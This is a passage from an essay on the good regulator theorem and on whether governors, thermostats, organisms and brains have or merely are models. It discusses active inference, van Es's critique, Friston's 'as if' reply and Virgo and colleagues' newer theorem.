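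Seth replies that the governor is an implicit model, because the position of the balls corresponds to variables in its environment that affect the engine's output. One can check this with the standard equations, which *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) sets out. The engine settles where cos ψ = G/k, where G is the load on the engine, ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, and k is a constant that relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque. Each load therefore has its own angle, and anyone who knew the angle could work out the load. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this makes the settled governor a model of the load.

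But this does not follow from their theorem, which applies only to regulators that achieve the minimum entropy. In the same equations, the engine settles at a speed proportional to 1/√G, so doubling the load slows it by about 29 per cent. The governor is also error-controlled, since it responds only once the speed has changed. Seth is right that the governor is a model in the 1970 sense, but it does not meet the theorem's conditions.

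Baltieri and colleagues then describe the governor in the terms of active inference, as an agent that predicts the angle of its own arms. Its generative model has two equations:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, x′ is its rate of change, z and w are noise, and ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle under the current load. The constant α sets how quickly x returns to ψ₀. If α is very large, the agent's estimate of x goes almost immediately to ψ₀ and stays there, so the agent can reduce its prediction error only by acting. Minimising free energy then makes the action change in proportion to −(ψ − ψ₀). With a convenient choice of constants, this is the standard equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium. As in the blood sugar example, the expectation is fixed and the agent acts to fulfil it.

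Baltieri and colleagues call it a "category mistake" to look for this generative model inside the governor, because the noise terms and the large α come from the person describing the governor. They note that one could also treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. If the mathematics of prediction error fits the governor, whose model is at most implicit, then a good fit to a brain is not enough to show that the brain contains an explicit model.

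### Why an explicit model would pay

Seth moves from implicit to explicit models because a sensory state can often have several causes, and a cause can often produce several sensory states. A pounding heart may come from climbing stairs, a fever or a nearby predator, and each calls for a different response. Under these conditions, Seth writes, "it will pay" to infer the most probable cause explicitly.

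This is a sensible argument about usefulness, but it is not part of the theorem, whose regulator never has to work out which of several causes produced a signal. Seth's case for explicit models therefore applies where the theorem's assumptions don't hold. Wentworth's version allows ambiguous signals, but without the added memory, a table listing the best action for every combination of signals would work as well as a model.

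Such a table soon becomes unwieldy. Ten signals with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, and the organism would have to inherit or learn an action for each one. A model of a few common causes takes far less space and can handle combinations the organism has never met. *Modeling and controlling the body in maladaptive ways* gives a similar practical reason, that models of the body allow accurate control over variables such as thirst. How useful a model is still depends on the organism and its surroundings.

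### Being a model and having a model

Seth later described the contrast between implicit and explicit models as the difference between being a model and having one, a distinction that also appears in his 2018 paper with Tsakiris. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) say that the Watt governor is best thought of as being a model of its environment, from the perspective of an outside observer, while a brain that implements a generative model and uses it for inference is better described as having one. They cite Conant and Ashby for the idea of being a model, so on this reading the theorem does not show that brains have models.

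Other writers easily overlook this distinction. *TEVSER*, a 2026 theory of how organisms represent themselves, states the theorem as the claim that every good regulator "must contain" a model of the system.

Seth and colleagues think the difference may be relevant to imagination, voluntary action and perhaps the contrast between conscious and unconscious perception. They suggest that scientists are justified in saying that a system has a model if this leads to new, testable predictions. Bongard's robot does well by this standard. Someone who knows that it compares candidate models can predict that it will make exploratory movements after losing a leg, and even which movements would be most informative. The equations of motion already predict everything the governor does.

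They add that the distinction comes in degrees, which makes it less clear where brains stand. In Virgo and colleagues' version of "having a model", an observer interprets a system's states as beliefs that change with its sensory input. They show that every good regulator has a model in this sense, though it may be trivial, so their version would not separate brains from governors. In a note to his reply to Wiese, Seth leaves open whether neural mechanisms really approximate Bayesian inference or whether Bayesian concepts are only a useful way to interpret them.

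### Organisms with simpler models

Corcoran and colleagues accept the free energy principle's claim that every adaptive organism embodies a generative model, but they ask what kind of model each organism needs. They compare three. The simplest belongs to an imaginary single-celled creature loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*. It expects to find nutrients, swims straight ahead while its prediction error is falling, and tumbles in a random new direction when the error rises. It can't tell one nutrient from another, but if all are equally nourishing, the machinery to distinguish them would only waste energy. Since it also keeps no record of where it has been, it may tumble out of a rich patch because of a momentary fluctuation. (Real *E. coli* do better, because they combine chemical signals over time.)

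The next creature has an internal clock and a model with more than one level. Its surroundings become colder and thicker at night, so swimming takes more energy. It cannot sense temperature, but it learns that it uses more energy at one phase of its cycle and moves its most demanding activities to the warmer hours. It can prepare for a disturbance before it arrives, but it still cannot compare alternative plans.

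The third kind of model also lets an organism work out what would happen under different courses of action and choose the one with the lowest expected free energy. For example, a hungry person might cook a meal instead of ordering one, staying hungry for longer to benefit their health or save money. Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for organisms with this kind of model. On their account, the need to regulate a body does not by itself require a model that can represent alternatives, because the two simpler creatures regulate themselves without one.

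The theory of bodily selfhood has a similar problem. *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (*Adaptive Behavior*, 2026) objects that Seth and Tsakiris do not distinguish the predictive regulation behind the feeling of being a body from the regulation that continues in dreamless sleep. During such sleep, the brain keeps adjusting heart rate and breathing before the need arises, apparently without that feeling. The paper therefore divides instrumental interoceptive inference into a conscious and an unconscious form. It suggests that the conscious form may also require moment-to-moment changes in the precision of bodily signals, and a model of the self that extends into the future and includes alternative courses of action.

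## Whose model it is: the charge of stretching the theorem, and the replies

The equations of active inference fit the Watt governor, but the person who writes the equations supplies the generative model in them. In *Living models or life modelled?* (2020), the philosopher Thomas van Es argues that the same is true of organisms. He criticizes how writings on the free energy principle use the word "model" and does not discuss Conant and Ashby. His argument still matters for anyone who cites their theorem in support of the principle, because it raises the question of what kind of model the theorem establishes.

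### The scientist's model and the organism's

A biologist might study a fish using a probability distribution that links the fish's states to those of the water around it. The claim that the fish itself uses such a distribution to find its way around needs separate evidence. Van Es thinks that writers on the free energy principle go from saying that the biologist uses the distribution to saying that the fish does, without justifying the step.

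Van Es's doctoral thesis, *Tools for Thought* (2021), which includes the earlier paper, traces how a passage of *Life as we know it* moves from describing organisms mathematically to saying that they make inferences. Friston starts from the fact that organisms resist disorder and describes this mathematically as keeping average surprise low. He notes that low surprise is equivalent to high evidence for a statistical model, and concludes that organisms use their sensations to infer the state of the world. But the equivalences hold between descriptions, and don't show that the organisms themselves infer anything. A hanging chain settles into the shape with the least potential energy, and an engineer can find that shape by solving a minimisation problem, but it doesn't follow that the chain solves one. Van Es makes the same point about meteorology, where nobody concludes from successful forecasts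 that the weather uses the forecaster's model.

Van Es also thinks the principle produces far too many models. Its users have applied Markov blankets to pendulum clocks, human cultures and parts of the World Wide Web, and some hold that an organism's surroundings model the organism. He doubts that a shifting collection of trees, plants and animals could implement a statistical model of anything. In his view, the mathematics picks out only covariation. The rings in a tree trunk covary with the tree's age, so a forester can read the age from them, but the tree doesn't use them to model its past. Van Es would accept the covariation as real and treat the model as a scientist's tool.

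Tree rings come close to being a model by Conant and Ashby's definition, since their number is a function of the tree's age. The 1970 theorem provides only a function from states to actions. Van Es could therefore accept the whole theorem and still deny that organisms have models.

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, agrees that the mathematical constructs are tools but calls van Es's argument for that conclusion "a nonstarter". Andrews argues that van Es confuses scientific models with generative models, which are only joint probability distributions, and wrongly assumes that every scientific model must represent something.

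Andrews separates a model's structure from its construal, which is what a scientist takes the structure to be about. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published equations for the rise and fall of chemical concentrations. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish had multiplied in the Adriatic when the First World War nearly stopped fishing there. The equations alone are about neither chemicals nor fish. Andrews regards the free energy principle as such a structure, with no empirical content until someone adds a construal. Describing an animal in terms of the principle already assumes a generative model, so we learn nothing about the animal by finding one in the description.

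Andrews doesn't discuss Conant and Ashby either, but the distinction applies well to their theorem. The proof concerns three sets and a table of probabilities. Conant and Ashby added a construal when they took the regulator to be a brain, and a proof can't show whether that construal fits.

### Friston's "as if"

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply to van Es and other critics that nobody has confused the map with the territory, because there are two different distributions. One is the generative model, which belongs to the scientist and covers the organism and its surroundings together. It "need not be encoded directly in the particle or agent" (they call anything with a Markov blanket a "particle"). The other is the recognition model, which belongs to the organism and consists of the beliefs about external states that one can read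 off its internal states. A scientist who uses the principle is therefore mapping a system that behaves as if it had its own map of the states outside it.

This answers the charge of confusion, but it means the organism has a model only in a weak sense. On one reading offered by Ramstead and colleagues, any two coupled things model each other in a "very trivial sense", because the state of each provides an estimate of the state of the other. They add that one need not assume that such a thing literally performs inference. Van Es calls this relation covariation rather than estimation, and I wonder how much of the dispute is about vocabulary.

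Ramstead and colleagues mention the good regulator theorem once, without citing the 1970 paper. The scientist's model is just the distribution that describes the whole system, so the system is its own best model, and they say one can read this as "a new take on the good regulator theorem". This is very different from Conant and Ashby's claim, which relates a regulator to something else that it regulates, whereas anything is a perfect model of itself. Ramstead and colleagues also link the idea to robots that work without internal representations, which other researchers usually count as evidence against Conant and Ashby.

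Ramstead and colleagues' second argument uses the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced in 1957. Under this principle, a scientist who knows only a few facts about a system should choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits them, to avoid assuming anything more. If all we know about a die is that it has six faces, we should give each face a probability of 1/6. Ramstead and colleagues argue that minimising free energy is equivalent to this, seen from the other side of the Markov blanket. They conclude that the free energy principle gives scientists the best possible model of a system, given what they know, and that an organism that models its surroundings optimally will use the same method. The first conclusion is advice to scientists, while the second assumes that organisms model their surroundings, and do so optimally, which is what the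 critics doubt.

Friston's *The Physics of ‘As If’* responds to Michael Kirchhoff's *The Idealized Mind* (2025), which argues that brains perform probabilistic inference only under an idealisation. Friston answers that "model" in this literature refers only to a generative model, and that it looks "as if" the brain makes sense of its inputs under such a model. By "as if" he means a mathematical equivalence, which he thinks is exact at a suitable scale. An astronomer can describe the moon's movement exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, although landing there requires knowing about the craters. Friston says that the activity of large groups of neurons can be described as inference with the same exactness.

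The astronomer's description of the moon may be exact, but it doesn't help anyone find a landing site. Similarly, an exact description of neural activity as inference would not explain how the neurons produce that activity, which is what people usually want to know when they ask whether a brain contains a model.

After these replies, the claim that agents must embody models means only that one can describe any system that meets the principle's conditions as if it inferred the causes of its sensations. This is weaker than Friston's 2010 statement, quoted by van Es, that "an agent must have an implicit generative model" of how its sensory data arise. Ramstead and colleagues note that some writers still argue that physical systems literally perform inference.

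### Persistence without a fixed pattern

Even the weaker claim assumes that the system settles into a stable long-run pattern. Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity by which living things produce and maintain themselves, deny that organisms persist in this way. People learn to drive, form habits and recover from injuries, and some animals go through metamorphosis. These changes alter what the organism can do, as well as which of its existing states it occupies. A defender of the principle could answer that a single stable pattern covers the organism's whole life, and that learning moves it from one part of the pattern to another. Enactivists reply that all of a person's activities would then be statistically routine, including those they take up for the first time.

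They also distinguish a system that persists from one that produces itself. A crystal keeps its form without making any of its own parts, while a cell continually regenerates the processes that produce it.

The enactivists are criticizing Friston's steady state here, but the 1970 theorem has a similar limitation. Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities of the states to drift, but they fix the lists of possible states, actions and outcomes, and all three lists change when a tadpole grows lungs and legs.

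Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, directly criticises Ashby's view of life, not the details of a proof. Ashby equated survival with stability under disturbance, so for him an organism differs from a pendulum returning to rest only in complexity. Nave's counterexample is the control centre of Britain's National Grid, which keeps the network at 400 kilovolts and uses AI to forecast demand and outages. The centre depends on its own success, because it would lose its power supply if it failed for long enough. Yet its copper and silicon would survive a blackout, and it could start again when the power returned. A cell without energy falls apart permanently, because its enzymes and membrane need constant repair by the metabolism they sustain.

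This weakens the inference from persistence to models, but it doesn't show that organisms can do without models, since a cell that has to rebuild itself still has to find food. Nave argues that organisms depend on changes that nobody could specify in advance. If she is right, we can't work out what an organism must contain from the stability of a fixed set of variables.

### Virgo and colleagues' theorem

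Unlike van Es and Andrews, Virgo and colleagues address Conant and Ashby's theorem itself. Their replacement includes time, feedback and partial information, which the 1970 proof lacks. They presented it at the 2025 Artificial Life conference, and researchers in that field have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model.

They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent's state x determines its action. The action and the environment's state y together determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading. The reading and the agent's old state then determine the agent's new state.

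An observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs (x, y) that count as success. G may restrict the environment, as when a thermostat regulates a room, or the agent itself, as when an animal regulates its own temperature. A regulating set R is a non-empty set of pairs inside G that the system never leaves once it is there. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. It only has to stay within limits, not minimise anything. This criterion fits Ashby's idea of essential variables, from which Seth's argument starts, much better than minimum entropy does.

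The belief that the observer attributes to an agent in state x consists of all the environment states that R allows alongside x:

B(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

One example is a thermostat with two states, heater on and heater off. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19°C or below, "middle" at 20°C and "warm" at 21°C or above. The thermostat turns the heater on after a cold reading, turns it off after a warm one, and otherwise leaves it alone. The observer wants the room to stay between 19 and 21 degrees.

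If the heater is on at 19 degrees, the room warms to 20 and then 21. The heater then goes off, and the room cools to 20 and then 19, where the cycle begins again. The regulating set contains the four pairs in this cycle: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. It excludes "on at 21", because the room would reach 22 a minute later. The thermostat therefore "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

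| Heater and belief | Next reading | What follows from belief and reading | New state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| On: 19 or 20 | Middle | 20 | On: 19 or 20 |
| On: 19 or 20 | Warm | 21 | Off: 20 or 21 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | Middle | 20 | Off: 20 or 21 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | Cold | 19 | On: 19 or 20 |

In the first row, a person who knew that the heater was on and the room was at 19 or 20 degrees could deduce that it would soon be at 20 or 21. The middle reading would then leave only 20. The thermostat's new belief, "19 or 20", is vaguer but consistent with this. Virgo and colleagues allow such forgetting, provided the new belief includes every possibility the evidence leaves open.

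The beliefs always update consistently because the system never leaves R. If y is in B(x), then the pair (x, y) is in R, so the next pair (x′, y′) is also in R, and y′ is in B(x′). Since R lies inside G, every belief also implies that the agent is currently meeting its goal. The reasoning also works in reverse, so Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply success. They acknowledge that these beliefs are the regulating set "in disguise", so saying that the agent has a model is, in this sense, another way of saying that it regulates.

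The 1970 theorem does not cover this thermostat or the one in Kennaway's objection. This thermostat also does not minimise entropy. Over its cycle the temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits, while a thermostat that switched the heater every minute could make the temperature alternate between 20 and 21 degrees, reducing the entropy to 1 bit.

### The doorstop and the observer

By the same theorem, a doorstop has a model. Because it has only one state, its only belief is that the environment is somewhere in R, which is always true. The model of the environment may be arbitrarily complicated, but nothing in the doorstop varies with it. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue, and expect many organisms and robots to fall between the two.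 They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to build a model first.

The observer's choices affect whether an agent counts as having a model and which beliefs the observer attributes to it. If the observer of the thermostat accepts any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees, a larger regulating set is available for the same thermostat, in which "on" goes with the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees and "off" with the belief that it is between 19 and 22. If the observer counts every state as good, then every agent is a good regulator and has a model. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how to interpret its success, but they add that the patterns which make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

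Virgo and colleagues also draw the informal corollary that every good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment, which is close to Friston's claim. An animal's good set may restrict only its body temperature. But the regulating set has to exclude surroundings that would push that temperature out of range, so each state of the body comes with a belief about what is outside. They suggest that the good set might consist of all the states in which the organism still exists. That would connect survival to having a model, but only in the sense in which a doorstop has one.

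Their work grew partly out of an attempt to remove the approximations from a 2019 version of Friston's argument, and B resembles the map from internal to external states in that version. They write that they do not know whether their result is precisely related to the free energy principle. Their systems are deterministic and move in discrete steps, while Friston's are noisy and continuous, and they say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to random systems.

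### The internal model principle and the algorithmic regulator

The internal model principle of control theory requires a more substantial model, a copy of whatever generates the disturbances, but it applies only to controllers that cancel those disturbances exactly and robustly. To cancel a steady draught of unknown strength, for example, a heating controller needs something like a running total of past errors, which holds its value once the error reaches zero and so reproduces the constancy of the draught. The on-off thermostat has no such component, and its room never settles at one temperature.

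In another 2025 paper, Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo connect this principle to beliefs. Virgo and colleagues say the paper in effect shows that being a model implies having one, in senses close to those of the newer theorem. But the result requires a controller that can fully observe the system it controls, which organisms can rarely do.

Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* assumes that the world and the regulator are both deterministic programs. It measures how simple the system's output is by the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and calls a regulator good if it makes the output simpler. Ruffini concludes that the more the regulator simplifies the output, the less probable it is that the two programs share little information. "Model" here means shared information. The result allows exceptions. For example, a switch that turns off a complicated machine makes the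 machine's output very simple, but the switch is too simple to contain much information about the machine.
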